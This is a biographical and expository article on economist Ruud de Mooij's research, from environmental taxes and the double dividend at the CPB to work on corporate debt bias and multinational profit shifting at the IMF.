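# Ruud de Mooij: Dutch tax economist, from the CPB to the IMF

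## Training in Rotterdam and the research on environmental taxes

Ruud de Mooij is a Dutch economist who studies how taxes change the behaviour of people and firms. He trained in econometrics in Rotterdam, started at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and moved in 1995 to the CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, the government's economic research institute. He became professor of public economics at Erasmus University Rotterdam in 2002. Later he joined the Fiscal Affairs Department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington, which advises member governments on taxes and public spending. In 2024 he and Era Dabla-Norris led an IMF staff note on how governments should tax and spend as generative AI spreads.

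In this research, the tax base is the income, spending or activity that a government taxes. Labour income is income from work, and capital income is the profits, interest, dividends and capital gains from owning assets. A tax distortion is the loss that arises when a tax changes the choices of people or firms. For example, a plumber would do an hour's work for €30, and a customer would pay €40. If the government takes 40 percent of the fee, the plumber would keep at most €24 and turns down the job. The government collects nothing, and the plumber and customer lose the €10 gain they could have shared.

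According to the curriculum vitae *Ruud A. de Mooij*, published by the International Institute of Public Finance, he took an MSc in econometrics at Erasmus University Rotterdam in 1992. He then worked both as an economist at the Ministry of Economic Affairs (1992–1995) and at the university's Research Centre for Economic Policy, OCFEB (1992–2002). Erasmus awarded him a PhD cum laude in 1999 for his thesis, *Environmental Taxation and the Double Dividend*. His supervisor was Lans Bovenberg, a public finance economist who had worked at the IMF, the ministry and the CPB, as Geels records in the interview *Lans Bovenberg*. De Mooij would also work at all three. He and Bovenberg had collaborated since at least 1992, the date of the first joint paper in RePEc's publication list *Ruud A. de Mooij*.

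### The double dividend and the 1994 model

Polluters harm others without paying for the damage. The standard remedy, which goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, is to tax the polluting activity at a rate equal to the damage that one more unit of it does to others. By the early 1990s several economists had added a second argument for this Pigouvian tax, that the government could use the revenue to cut taxes on labour, which discourage work. Society would then receive a double dividend, a cleaner environment and a tax system that does less harm to the economy. Advocates of carbon taxes supported this argument with high estimates of the losses from existing taxes, since larger losses seemed to mean a larger gain from replacing those taxes.

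In *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation*, a five-page paper in the *American Economic Review*, Bovenberg and de Mooij (1994) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their model economy has identical households and uses a single input, labour, to produce clean consumption goods, dirty consumption goods and public services. Households decide how much to work and how to divide their spending between clean and dirty goods, and each ignores its own small contribution to pollution. The government must finance a fixed amount of public services from taxes on wages and dirty goods. It has no lump-sum tax, a fixed amount per person that distorts nothing because nobody can reduce it by working less or shopping differently.

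For a small change in the mix of the two taxes, the effect on welfare in money terms has two parts:

change in welfare = (wage tax per hour × change in hours worked) + (pollution tax − marginal damage) × change in dirty consumption

The first part arises because an extra hour of work is worth more to society than to the worker, who pays part of the earnings in tax. The second compares the tax revenue lost when people buy one less unit of a polluting good with the damage avoided. If there were no wage tax, the first part would be zero and the best pollution tax would equal the damage, as Pigou held. When wages are taxed, the best pollution tax depends on how hours worked change.

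In the model, people work fewer hours when a pollution tax pays for a lower tax on wages. People work for what their wages will buy, and a tax on dirty goods raises prices and so lowers the real after-tax wage, much as a tax on labour does. The cut in the wage tax does not fully make up for this, because the pollution tax has the narrower base and people can escape it by switching to clean goods.

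An invented example shows the shortfall. A household buys 10 units of a dirty good under a tax of €1 per unit, and the government doubles the tax to €2. If the household still bought 10 units, it would pay €10 more, and the government could return all of it through a lower wage tax. If the household instead cuts its purchases to 8 units, revenue rises from €10 to €16, which pays for only €6 of wage-tax relief. But the household loses about €9: €8 in additional tax on the units it still buys, and roughly €1 from giving up two units that it preferred to the alternatives. The wage-tax relief therefore leaves it about €3 short. It also gets cleaner air, but it gets that whether or not it works, while the €3 loss reduces its reward for working.

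Whether people respond by working less depends on the uncompensated wage elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in hours when the real wage changes by one percent. A lower wage means that people give up less income by taking time off, which reduces hours, but it also makes them poorer, which increases hours. Bovenberg and de Mooij assumed that the first effect is stronger, citing empirical studies that mostly found a positive elasticity. Employment then falls. In their formula, the loss of employment is larger when households can more easily replace dirty goods with clean ones, so a tax that is good at reducing pollution raises less money for cutting wage taxes. The loss also requires an existing pollution tax, because a first small increase from zero has no revenue to erode.

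When the pollution tax equals the damage, the second part of the welfare equation is zero. A slight reduction in the tax then causes no net environmental loss, but it raises employment, which is a gain as long as wages are taxed. The best pollution tax is therefore below the Pigouvian level. If the elasticity were zero, hours would not change and the full Pigouvian tax would still be best.

Economists often express this result with the marginal cost of public funds, which is what it costs society to raise one more unit of revenue, distortions included:

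best pollution tax = marginal damage ÷ marginal cost of public funds

The 1994 note does not contain this formula, which Jacobs and de Mooij (2015), in *Pigou meets Mirrlees*, credit to Agnar Sandmo (1975) and to Bovenberg and Rick van der Ploeg (1994). The note does establish the matching condition: when the environment does not affect the choice between work and leisure, the cost of funds exceeds one if the labour-supply elasticity is positive. For example, if a tonne of pollution does damage of 20 and the cost of funds is 1.25, the formula gives a tax of 16. At that rate, the last tonne that people avoid costs the treasury 16 in lost revenue. Replacing this revenue through other taxes costs society 16 × 1.25 = 20, which equals the damage avoided. For carbon, Jacobs and de Mooij calculate a tax of about $25 a tonne from damage of $33 a tonne and a cost of funds of 1.3.

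Large distortions in the existing tax system therefore weaken the case for pollution taxes, because a clean environment competes with schools and roads for money that is expensive to raise. Bovenberg and de Mooij found the same in *Environmental taxes and labor-market distortions* (1994), using a general equilibrium model (a model of a whole economy in which wages, prices and jobs all adjust). Their model describes a small trading country where both firms and households use polluting goods such as energy. World markets fix the prices of goods and the return on capital, so the wage is the only price that can adjust at home.

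How a government uses the revenue still matters. If it pays the money out as equal lump sums instead of cutting the wage tax, employment falls further. Emission rules that raise no revenue have the same drawback, because they in effect give away pollution rights for free. A government that taxes pollution should therefore use the proceeds to lower distorting taxes. Goulder (1995), in *Environmental Taxation and the Double Dividend*, called this the weak version of the double dividend. The 1994 papers cast doubt on the strong version, in which the tax system as a whole becomes less distorting.

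### Fullerton's objection and the later extensions

The American economist Don Fullerton accepted the model but thought readers would misunderstand its main result. His comment, *Environmental levies and distortionary taxation* (1997), focuses on what "the pollution tax" refers to. Bovenberg and de Mooij set the tax on clean goods at zero and raised other revenue by taxing wages. But people spend their wages on goods, so a tax on wages is equivalent to a uniform tax on everything they buy, as Fullerton had already pointed out in *Second-Best Pollution Taxes* (1996).

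For example, suppose the government taxes wages at 20 percent and dirty goods at 16 percent, and leaves clean goods untaxed. A worker keeps 80 cents of each euro earned, and goods that cost €1 before tax sell for €1.00 if clean and €1.16 if dirty. If the government instead abolishes the wage tax and taxes clean goods at 25 percent and dirty goods at 45 percent, the worker keeps the whole euro but faces prices of €1.25 and €1.45. An hour's work buys exactly as much of either good as before, yet the tax on dirty goods has gone from 16 to 45 percent. If the damage is 20 percent of the pre-tax price, the first rate is below the Pigouvian rate and the second is above it.

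The gap between the tax on dirty goods and the tax on clean ones therefore stays below the Pigouvian level. A government that needs more revenue may raise both, though it should raise the tax on dirty goods by less. Fullerton called the finding against the strong double dividend "important and correct", so the dispute changed how economists should state the 1994 note's result but not the economics behind it. The choice of description can still matter in practice, since some taxes are easier to collect than others.

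Bovenberg and de Mooij published a two-page reply directly after the comment. De Mooij incorporated Fullerton's point into his later work. In their 2015 paper, he and Jacobs cite it when they set the tax on clean goods to zero. They also criticise the usual measure of the cost of funds because its result depends on which tax is set to zero, even when nothing in the economy differs.

Schöb (1997), in *Environmental Taxes and Pre-Existing Distortions*, called the problem "the normalization trap". Metcalf, in a note that shares the 1994 paper's title, *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation*, credited that paper with starting a large literature but considered its emphasis on tax rates misguided. William Jaeger objected more strongly, arguing that the corrective part of the tax on a dirty good always equals the Pigouvian rate. In his account, the gap between the taxes on dirty and clean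 goods can still be higher or lower than that rate, because a corrective tax changes the best tax for raising revenue. Much of this disagreement is about how to divide a single tax into a corrective part and a revenue-raising part.

De Mooij and Bovenberg themselves added a more substantial qualification. Their 1994 note leaves out capital and assumes a tax system with no other faults. De Mooij and Bovenberg (1997), in *Environmental tax reform and endogenous growth*, found that a shift from taxes on output to taxes on pollution may raise economic growth, because less pollution makes capital more productive and because part of the tax burden moves from the return on investment to profits. If both effects are large, the best pollution tax may exceed the Pigouvian level. De Mooij and Bovenberg (1998), in *Environmental Taxes, International Capital Mobility and Inefficient Tax Systems*, likewise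 found that once capital enters production, a green tax reform may raise private incomes as well as environmental quality. Such gains depend on a tax system that was badly designed to begin with, and a government could in principle fix the design without addressing pollution.

After his retirement, Bovenberg told Geels that the work had never disproved that environmental taxes are useful. In his view, they work well for the climate transition but do not seem able to achieve several goals at once.

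### Redistribution and the return of the Pigouvian tax

Two decades after the first note, de Mooij and Bas Jacobs, an economist at Erasmus University, re-examined its central result. They started from an inconsistency in the older models, which exclude a lump-sum tax even though their households are identical. Economists usually justify the exclusion by saying that it would be unfair to charge rich and poor the same amount, but this reason does not apply when no household is richer than another. There is therefore no reason in these models to tax wages, since a lump-sum tax would raise the money without distortion.

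Jacobs and de Mooij therefore changed two assumptions. In their model, people differ in earning ability, which the government cannot observe directly, as in James Mirrlees's 1971 model of income taxation. The government can also pay everyone the same lump-sum transfer or charge everyone the same lump-sum tax. It still taxes wages, but now to redistribute income.

The second change brings the marginal cost of public funds down to one. A government that needs another euro can trim the transfer without distorting anyone's choices. The wage tax still discourages work, but the government has set it at the point where the harm from raising it slightly equals the benefit of distributing income more equally. At that point, discouraging work a little more through a pollution tax causes no net loss, as long as the pollution tax redistributes income as a wage tax does. Dividing the damage by one leaves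 it unchanged, so the carbon tax in their example rises from $25 back to $33.

The weak double dividend disappears as well. In the 1994 note, using the revenue to lower wage taxes was better than using it for lump-sum payments. Here the two are equally good, because lowering the wage tax reduces redistribution by as much as it improves efficiency.

In the paper's simplest case, the best tax equals the damage exactly only if three further conditions hold. Rich and poor must spend the same share of their budgets on dirty goods, clean and dirty goods must go together with leisure equally, and additional income must not change how much people work. If poor households spend relatively more on polluting goods and the income tax has a single rate, the best pollution tax may be lower than the damage. Petrol seems to go together with leisure, which is a reason to tax it more. These adjustments depend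 on who buys the good and when, and none is a general reduction for the cost of raising revenue. Louis Kaplow had reached a similar conclusion in 2012, but by assuming that the government could adjust the income tax at every income level to cancel the pollution tax's distributional effects.

This result depends mainly on the condition that the government has set its taxes and transfers optimally by its own standards, which real governments may not have done. Jacobs and de Mooij also worked out the case where it has not, by holding the transfer at an arbitrary level. If the tax system redistributes too much, the cost of funds exceeds one and the best pollution tax is again below the Pigouvian rate. If it redistributes too little, the cost of funds is less than one and the best pollution tax is above the Pigouvian rate. An economist who puts the cost of funds at 1.3 is therefore taking the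 political position, perhaps without noticing, that the government should redistribute less. The 1994 model has this position built in, because its households are identical, which makes redistribution worth nothing and any tax on wages already too high.

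## Taxes on work and companies at the CPB and Erasmus University

De Mooij joined the CPB four years before he finished his thesis. The bureau works independently of ministers. It makes the forecasts the government bases its budget on and calculates how proposed taxes and benefits would affect jobs and incomes. Before elections, it also calculates these effects for the programmes of political parties that ask.

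His curriculum vitae at the International Institute of Public Finance lists four posts at the CPB. He started in the applied general equilibrium unit (1995–1999), headed the European comparative analysis unit (1999–2004) and managed the research programme on the welfare state (2004–2008). In 2008 he became head of the sector for the labour market and the welfare state. From 2002 he also held a chair at Erasmus University. His research topics followed his CPB posts fairly closely, moving from Dutch taxes on labour to company taxes across Europe.

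### A model of the Dutch labour market

The CPB used a general equilibrium model called MIMIC to study Dutch taxes and benefits. In the 1994 note on environmental taxes, households choose how many hours to work. MIMIC also includes people who want a job but cannot find one, the problem Dutch governments of the 1990s most wanted to solve.

In the model, unions and employers' organisations bargain over wages, and employers then decide how many people to hire. A union can hold out for more when its members have a good alternative, such as a generous unemployment benefit, another job or work off the books. When the replacement rate, the benefit as a share of the after-tax wage, is high, workers lose little income if they lose their jobs, so wages rise and firms hire fewer people. A higher average tax rate also raises wages, because workers recover part of the tax from their employers. A higher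 marginal rate, the tax on the next guilder earned, lowers them slightly, because the government would take more of any pay rise. In the Dutch data behind the model, the effect of the average rate is six times as strong as that of the marginal rate.

Employers with vacancies and people without work must also find each other. A contact leads to a job only if the worker would produce enough to justify the lowest wage the employer is allowed to pay, and the wage is high enough for the worker to accept. The first condition mostly keeps out unskilled and long-term unemployed people, while the second matters more for those who lost their jobs recently. Higher benefits make people search less and hold out for better pay.

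MIMIC has 40 types of household, because people respond to taxes differently. If wages rise by 1 percent, the lower earner in a couple works about 1 percent more, but most main earners work only about 0.1 percent more.

In *Tax reform and the Dutch labor market* (2000), Bovenberg, de Mooij and his CPB colleague Johan Graafland used the model to compare ways of cutting taxes. Each cut costs 0.5 percent of national income before anyone changes their behaviour, and the government pays for it by spending less on public services. The table shows the long-run effects of four of these cuts, in percentage points for unemployment and in percent for the other columns.

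| Tax cut | Unemployment | Unemployment among the unskilled | Employment | Income of a single person on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for everyone | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| Tax credit for all workers | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Tax credit for workers with low hourly wages | −0.8 | −1.7 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Lower top rate of income tax | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

The first two rows show the conflict between equality and employment. A tax credit is an amount that people subtract from their tax bill. If everyone receives it, including people on benefits, the poorest gain but unemployment hardly changes. If only workers receive it, the same money pays for a credit twice as large, which widens the gap between income from work and income from benefits. Unemployment then falls five times as much. People on benefits become slightly poorer, because Dutch benefits follow the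 wages that unions negotiate, and those wages fall. However, some of them find work, and their incomes rise a good deal.

Limiting the credit to low-paid workers reduces unemployment further, but gives people less reason to learn a better-paid skill or report all their wages. In the third row, a full-time worker who earns up to 120 percent of the minimum wage receives 2,500 guilders a year (about €1,130). The credit then shrinks to zero at 180 percent. With a minimum wage of about 30,000 guilders, a worker in that range loses roughly 14 cents of credit for each additional guilder of pay, on top of ordinary income tax. In the simulation, skills decline by 0.4 percent and undeclared work grows by 2 percent. The cut in the top rate, by contrast, encourages people to work longer hours and to train, but does little for those without a job.

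The Dutch cabinet included a credit much like the one in the third row in a white paper on the future of the tax system. The ranking of the four options is more reliable than the exact figures. Bovenberg and his co-authors based the wage equation on Dutch data, but acknowledged that the evidence on training was weak and had to guess how strongly firms respond to taxes when they pay wages off the books.

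### Comparing studies of tax and foreign investment

When de Mooij turned to comparing European countries in 1999, governments were lowering company taxes to attract foreign firms. Dozens of economists had estimated how much investment a lower tax brings in, but their results were hard to compare because some reported the effect of a 1 percent change in the tax rate, others the effect of a one percentage point change, and others a figure in dollars.

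*Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* (2001), which De Mooij wrote with his CPB colleague Sjef Ederveen, converted the results of 25 studies into one measure. The survey appeared in a journal in 2003. The measure was the semi-elasticity, the percentage change in foreign investment when the host country's tax rate rises by one percentage point. Suppose one study finds that investment falls by 0.7 percent when a 35 percent tax rate rises by a hundredth, to 35.35 percent. A full percentage point is almost three times as large an increase, so the semi-elasticity is −2. If another study finds that each percentage point reduces a country's $1 billion of foreign investment by $30 million, the semi-elasticity is −3.

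The 25 studies yielded 371 estimates with an average of −4.7. Without the 20 most extreme values, the average was −3.3. This became the survey's central estimate, meaning that a tax rate one percentage point lower goes with 3.3 percent more foreign investment. The estimates ranged from −84.5 to +17.8, both from the same study, and more than half did not differ significantly from zero.

De Mooij and Ederveen then examined which features of a study were associated with high or low estimates. The kind of investment mattered most. New factories and extensions responded strongly to taxes, while takeovers of existing firms responded weakly or even in the opposite direction. This is plausible, because a takeover only changes who owns a factory, and a higher tax reduces its value to domestic and foreign owners alike. Takeovers made up more than 60 percent of foreign direct investment in rich countries,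 so the usual statistics are a poor guide to where firms build. However, the finding depends on one study, the only one in the sample that separated factories from takeovers.

That study also supplied 95 of the 371 estimates. Pooled estimates from the same authors and data are not independent, and a researcher who tries many variants gets more weight than one who reports a single result. Selection is another problem, and the economist Jeffrey Frankel had asked whether authors, journals or the reviewer had picked the results in an earlier survey. De Mooij and Ederveen included unpublished papers to reduce this risk, but could not include results that nobody had written up. An average of studies that measure different things may also describe none of them well.

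They extended the survey in *What a difference does it make?* (2006) and again in *Corporate tax elasticities* (2008), which also covered other ways firms respond to tax. The 2008 article expressed each response as a change in the corporate tax base. The Tax Justice Network (2016), a campaign group, quotes the article's total as −3.1, with profit shifting between countries as the largest part at −1.2.

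The total suggests that cutting the tax costs a government little. If company profits are 100 and the rate falls from 25 to 24 percent, revenue would drop from 25 to 24 if nothing else changed. With a semi-elasticity of −3.1, profits rise to 103.1 and revenue is 24.7, so the government gets back about three quarters of what it gave up. The Tax Justice Network objected that politicians cut taxes based on such figures, which it considers far too uncertain for that. Some of the additional profits may be income that the same government used to tax in another way, a problem de Mooij himself did much to document.

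### Owners who turn themselves into companies

Between 1985 and 2006 the average corporate tax rate in the 15 older members of the European Union fell from 48 percent to below 30 percent. Revenue from the tax nevertheless rose, from about 2 percent of national income in the early 1980s to between 2.5 and 3 percent. Economists usually attributed this to the deductions governments had abolished when they lowered rates. But measures of the tax burden that account for deductions had fallen too, so part of the increase remained unexplained.

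De Mooij investigated another explanation with Gaëtan Nicodème, an economist at the European Commission, where de Mooij was a visiting fellow in October 2006. Many business owners can choose to pay income tax as self-employed people or set up a company that pays corporate tax. Suppose a self-employed architect makes a profit of €100,000 and pays 45 percent income tax on the last €40,000, which is €18,000. The architect then sets up a company, takes a salary of €60,000 and leaves the other €40,000 in the company, which pays 25 percent tax on it, or €10,000. The architect's work has not changed, but corporate tax revenue has gone up by €10,000 and income tax revenue has gone down by €18,000. The treasury may recover some of the difference later if it taxes the money when the architect takes it out of the company.

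Tax is only one consideration. A company protects its owner's private property if the business fails, and it can raise money more easily, but it also brings paperwork and often requires a minimum amount of capital. De Mooij and Nicodème (2008), in *Corporate tax policy and incorporation in the EU*, assumed that owners weigh these advantages and costs against the tax difference, and estimated an equation of this form:

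share of businesses that are companies = constant + β × (personal tax rate − corporate tax rate) + other factors

If owners respond to tax, β is positive. The data came from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and covered 17 European countries and 60 sectors for up to six years between 1997 and 2003. Earlier American studies had mostly followed one country over time, with few changes in tax rates. De Mooij and Nicodème calculated the tax difference from the top rate of income tax and the corporate rate for small firms. The other factors included the minimum capital and the number of procedures needed to start a business. They left out partnerships, which may fall under either tax, but found broadly the same results when including these firms in either group.

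On average, 36 percent of active businesses were companies, but they employed 82 percent of the workers. De Mooij and Nicodème found a semi-elasticity of 1.0, which means that when the gap between the two tax rates widens by one percentage point, the share of companies rises by 1 percent, for example from 36 to 36.36 percent. American estimates had ranged from almost zero to about three times as much, though they did not all measure the same response.

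This effect mattered because the tax gap was large, having grown from about 12 percentage points in the early 1990s to more than 20. De Mooij and Nicodème calculated that between 12 and 21 percent of corporate tax revenue came from income that owners had moved out of the personal income tax. Without the gap, corporate tax revenue would have been about 2.25 percent of national income instead of 2.7 percent. The widening of the gap since the early 1990s raised revenue by 0.25 percentage points of national income, which explains a substantial part of the puzzle.

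They also calculated that a government regains 24 cents of each euro by which it cuts corporate tax, because more owners set up companies, but loses more than that in income tax, as in the architect's case. Looking only at corporate tax revenue therefore underestimates the cost of tax competition, as de Mooij and Nicodème (2008) argued in *How Corporate Tax Competition Reduces Personal Tax Revenue*. An earlier draft, *Corporate Tax Policy, Entrepreneurship and Incorporation in the EU* (2007), also examined whether lower corporate taxes lead more people to start businesses, and found no clear effect.

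The paper won the Peggy and Richard Musgrave Prize of the International Institute of Public Finance in 2007. The relabelling of labour income as profit returned in the later debate on AI and taxation. The main finding has held up, but the amount of money involved is less certain. The estimated share of corporate tax revenue that comes from relabelling was 10 to 17 percent in the June 2007 version and 12 to 21 percent later. The estimate also extrapolates the effect of small differences in tax rates to a gap of 20 points. Lejour and Massenz (2020), in *Income Shifting and Organizational Form Choice*, repeated the exercise for 24 European countries between 2000 and 2016. They found that widening the gap by one point raises the share of companies among active firms by 0.8 percent, close to the original result, but raises their share of employment by only 0.3 percent. The businesses that change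 their legal form thus seem to be mostly small. If their profits are small as well, the share of revenue from relabelling is probably lower than de Mooij and Nicodème calculated.

### Whether the corporate tax would survive

Falling tax rates raised the question in the title of de Mooij's 2005 article, *Will Corporate Income Taxation Survive?*, which reviewed the evidence on how companies respond to the tax. According to de Mooij and Nicodème, he found that an average EU country that lowers its rate regains about 12 percent of the cost through foreign investment and another 20 to 30 percent because multinationals report more of their profits there. The effects on other investment and on borrowing were much smaller.

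These figures imply that the tax could remain a source of revenue, since a government that cuts it still loses more than half of the money. They also help explain why rates kept falling. Much of the regained revenue comes at the expense of other countries, and it disappears when they cut their rates too. De Mooij had already supported a common minimum rate in a short 2004 article, listed on RePEc as *A minimum corporate tax rate in the EU combines the best of two worlds*.

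De Mooij and Nicodème added a reason to keep the corporate tax regardless of how much it raises. They described its fundamental purpose as protecting the personal income tax, and warned that tax competition between countries undermines this purpose. If the corporate rate fell to zero, the architect could leave €40,000 a year in the company and pay no tax on it until taking the money out.

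## Corporate debt, profit shifting and tax advice at the IMF

De Mooij's first IMF papers appeared in April and May 2011. He later headed the Tax Policy Division of the Fiscal Affairs Department and eventually became one of the department's deputy directors, according to the IMF's *Ruud de Mooij*. He seems to have been an adviser between those two posts, because the undated conference biography *Ruud De Mooij* gives that as his title and mentions that he had earlier headed the division.

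The division advises and trains officials in member countries on tax policy, studies current tax questions and supports the IMF's country teams on tax, according to the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation. De Mooij has worked on such advice in more than 25 countries. A government that collects too little might ask which exemptions cost it the most and whether its tax office could administer a new tax. The answers may go into a medium-term revenue strategy, a multi-year plan for changing tax laws and their enforcement.

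### Debt bias

Most countries let a company deduct the interest on its loans from its taxable profit, but not the return it pays to shareholders. Suppose a company invests €100, earns a return of 5 percent and faces a 25 percent tax. If it borrowed the money at 5 percent, the interest takes up the whole €5 and the company owes no tax. If it issued shares, it owes €1.25 and has €3.75 left for the shareholders. The investment would have to earn €6.67 for shareholders to receive the €5 that a lender would. Economists call this tax advantage of borrowing "debt bias".

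A company can skip a dividend in a bad year but not an interest payment, so companies with large debts fail more easily, and their suppliers and lenders may fail too. The financial crisis had just shown how much damage such failures can do. In *The Tax Elasticity of Corporate Debt*, De Mooij (2011) compared the existing studies and found that each additional percentage point of corporate tax typically raises a company's debt by 0.17 to 0.28 percent of its assets. At a tax rate of 25 percent, a company with assets of €100 million would therefore owe between €4 million and €7 million more than it would without the tax. He also found that the effect had grown over time.

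Most researchers had left banks out of such studies, presumably because they expected banks to make these decisions differently. Regulators require banks to finance part of their assets with shareholders' money, or equity, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. But banks hold on average over 60 percent more equity than this minimum, so taxes could still influence them. In *Debt, Taxes, and Banks*, Keen and de Mooij (2012) modelled a bank that weighs the tax saved by borrowing against the penalty it would face if losses pushed its equity below the minimum. This penalty makes banks less sensitive to tax than other companies. But lenders who expect the state to rescue a bank lend to it more cheaply, which may make banks more sensitive.

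Keen and de Mooij tested which effect is stronger with data on 14,377 commercial banks in 82 countries from 2001 to 2009. A tax rate 10 percentage points higher raised bank debt by 1.8 percent of assets at first and by 2.7 percent in the long run, almost the same as for other companies. This is a large change for a bank, since one that finances 90 percent of its assets with debt would see its equity fall from 10 to 7.3 percent of assets in the long run.

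When Keen and de Mooij took account of each country's capital requirements, the long-run effect fell from 2.7 to 1.5 percent of assets. The largest 5 percent of banks, which held 58 percent of all bank assets, hardly responded to tax. A tax reform would therefore have the least effect on the banks whose failure would do the most harm, which Keen and de Mooij saw as an argument for limiting bank debt directly. In *Taxation and Corporate Debt* (2016), Jost Heckemeyer and de Mooij again found similar average effects for banks and other companies, close to 0.2 for each additional point of tax, and weaker effects in larger banks.

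### Two ways to remove the bias

A government can tax debt and equity more similarly by restricting the deduction for interest or adding a deduction for equity. De Mooij's work on these remedies began with a short policy note, *Tax Biases to Debt Finance* (2011).

No country has abolished the interest deduction. A country that did so alone might tax interest that another country also taxes, and companies with old loans would suddenly owe much more tax. About 60 countries instead cap the deduction, but most of these caps apply only to loans between companies in the same group. In *Curbing Corporate Debt Bias* (2017), De Mooij and Hebous tested whether the caps work, using the accounts of non-financial companies in 60 countries from 2005 to 2014. The accounts were consolidated, so they showed only debt to lenders outside the group. Caps on loans within a group had no significant effect on this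 debt, while caps on all interest reduced it by about 5 percent of assets.

The alternative is an allowance for corporate equity, a deduction for the normal return on shareholders' money. In the example above, the company that issued €100 in shares would deduct €5, just like the one that borrowed. If the investment earned €8, both would pay 25 percent of the remaining €3. The tax then falls only on profits above the normal return, so it no longer discourages investments that just break even.

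Several countries, including Belgium and Italy, had introduced such an allowance by 2016. In the IMF's *Fixing the Great Distortion* (2016), de Mooij, Michael Keen and Alexander Tieman compared Belgian companies with a control group built from companies in other countries. The ratio of debt to assets was almost 20 percentage points lower in Belgian non-financial companies and almost 14 points lower in banks. These effects are surprisingly large, because with a response of 0.28 per point of tax, removing the bias would lower the ratio by 20 points only if the tax rate were about 70 percent. Multinationals may have moved equity into their Belgian subsidiaries to claim the deduction, in which case some of the fall in debt was only on paper.

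The main obstacle is cost. De Mooij, Keen and Tieman estimated that an allowance for all equity would reduce corporate tax revenue by 5 to 12 percent. If it covered only equity added after a certain date, the loss in the first year would be about 1 percent. That version would still reward companies for financing new investment with shares, but would give them no tax relief for equity they already had.

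### How multinationals shift profits

Loans between companies in the same group can reduce the group's tax bill without making the group as a whole more likely to fail. If a subsidiary in a country with a 10 percent tax lends to one in a country with a 30 percent tax, every €100 of interest cuts the group's tax by €30 in the second country and adds €10 in the first. In *International Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2019), Beer, de Mooij and Liu reviewed the evidence on this and other ways of reporting profit in a low-tax country when the activity that earned it took place elsewhere.

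One method is to manipulate prices within the group. If the subsidiary in the 30 percent country sells parts worth €100 to its sister company for €80, €20 of profit moves to the 10 percent country and the tax on it falls from €6 to €2. Most countries require the group to charge the price that unrelated companies would agree on, but that price is hard to establish if nobody else sells the same parts.

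Patents and trademarks are even harder to value, and a group can transfer them to a subsidiary that did not help develop them. Trademarks respond to tax about three times as strongly as patents, probably because patents are more closely tied to real research.

Groups also exploit tax treaties. Many countries tax the interest, royalties and dividends that companies send abroad, but lower the rate on payments to countries they have a treaty with. A group can then route its payments through the country with the best treaty. According to one study in the review, this has cost countries in sub-Saharan Africa that signed a treaty with an investment hub about 8.5 percent of revenue. In the working-paper version of the review, Beer, de Mooij and Liu (2018) cited 15 percent from the same study.

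To measure profit shifting as a whole, researchers usually compare subsidiaries that face different tax rates:

log of reported profit = ε × (local tax rate − average tax rate in the rest of the group) + other factors

The other factors include staff and assets, because a larger subsidiary should earn more wherever it is. If groups shift profits, ε is negative, and its size is the semi-elasticity of reported profit. Beer and colleagues collected 402 estimates from 37 papers. When a paper reported many estimates, they gave each one less weight, which de Mooij had not done in his 2001 survey of foreign investment.

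The simple average was 1.59, but Beer and colleagues arrived at 0.98 after adjusting for differences in data and method. An estimate of 0.98 means that a subsidiary whose tax rate is 10 percentage points above the average in the rest of its group would report roughly 10 percent less profit than it otherwise would.

They also found that the response had grown, from 0.6 in 1990 to 1.5 in 2015. The abstract of the 2018 version gave 1.5, while the journal version gives 1, which is the safer summary. The unadjusted estimates fell over time, and the upward trend appears only after the adjustments. The newest data in the 37 papers were from 2012, so the 2015 figure is an extrapolation. Even 1 may be too high. Suspiciously many results lie just above the usual threshold for statistical significance and few have the wrong sign, which suggests that researchers or journals held back weaker findings.

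### What profit shifting costs

Beer and colleagues then used the 1.5 figure to simulate the effect on corporate tax revenue in 81 countries in 2015.

| Countries | Change in corporate tax revenue | Change as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −17.2% | −0.42% |
| 15 largest economies | −4.1% | −0.11% |
| 15 countries with the lowest tax rates | +19.8% | +0.43% |
| All 81 countries | −2.6% | −0.07% |

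Seven large economies gain in this simulation because their tax rates are below those elsewhere. The United States alone loses roughly $62 billion, but the net worldwide loss is about $49 billion because the gains of low-tax countries offset much of what other countries lose.

De Mooij had earlier contributed to a much higher estimate in *Base erosion, profit-shifting and developing countries*, written with Ernesto Crivelli and Keen. The paper covers 173 countries over 33 years. If one country lowers its tax rate, taxable profits elsewhere may fall because companies build their next factory in that country or merely report more profit there. The three economists separated these effects and calculated the revenue lost through avoidance. Previous research had dealt almost entirely with rich countries, but they found that the tax base in developing countries responds much more strongly to foreign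 tax rates than it does in rich ones.

Their total was about $650 billion a year. Cobham and Janský later repeated the exercise and got about $500 billion. Most of the reduction was in the losses of rich countries, which widened the gap between them and developing countries. Results for individual countries are much less reliable. The ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, described the model as "rather mechanical", because the loss it assigns to a country depends only on tax rates and the size of the economy. Countries with very different laws can therefore show the same loss as a share of national income.

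De Mooij co-wrote the work behind both the $650 billion and the $49 billion figures. They differ partly because the lower one subtracts the gains of low-tax countries and partly because they rely on different data. Studies of whole countries generally find much stronger responses than studies of individual companies, and Beer and colleagues list this gap as an unsolved puzzle. National data may capture slow adjustments and forms of avoidance that company accounts miss, such as arranging a business so that it never becomes taxable in a country. But estimates based on national data may also include changes in profit that have other causes. The evidence that developing countries are more exposed is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much money they lose.

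Beer and colleagues also noted that little research examines whether companies switch to another method of avoiding tax when a government blocks one, or how rules against avoidance affect real investment. In 2018 de Mooij and Liu had found that stricter rules on the prices charged within a corporate group lead multinationals to invest less in buildings and equipment. A country that acts alone may therefore recover some revenue but lose some investment.

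### Dividing profits between countries

Profit shifting is possible because countries tax each subsidiary as if it were a separate company. Governments could instead add up the profit of the whole group and divide it among themselves by a formula. De Mooij wrote about this option with Shafik Hebous and Li Liu in Cnossen and Jacobs's *Ontwerp voor een beter belastingstelsel* (2019), a book of proposals for the Dutch tax system.

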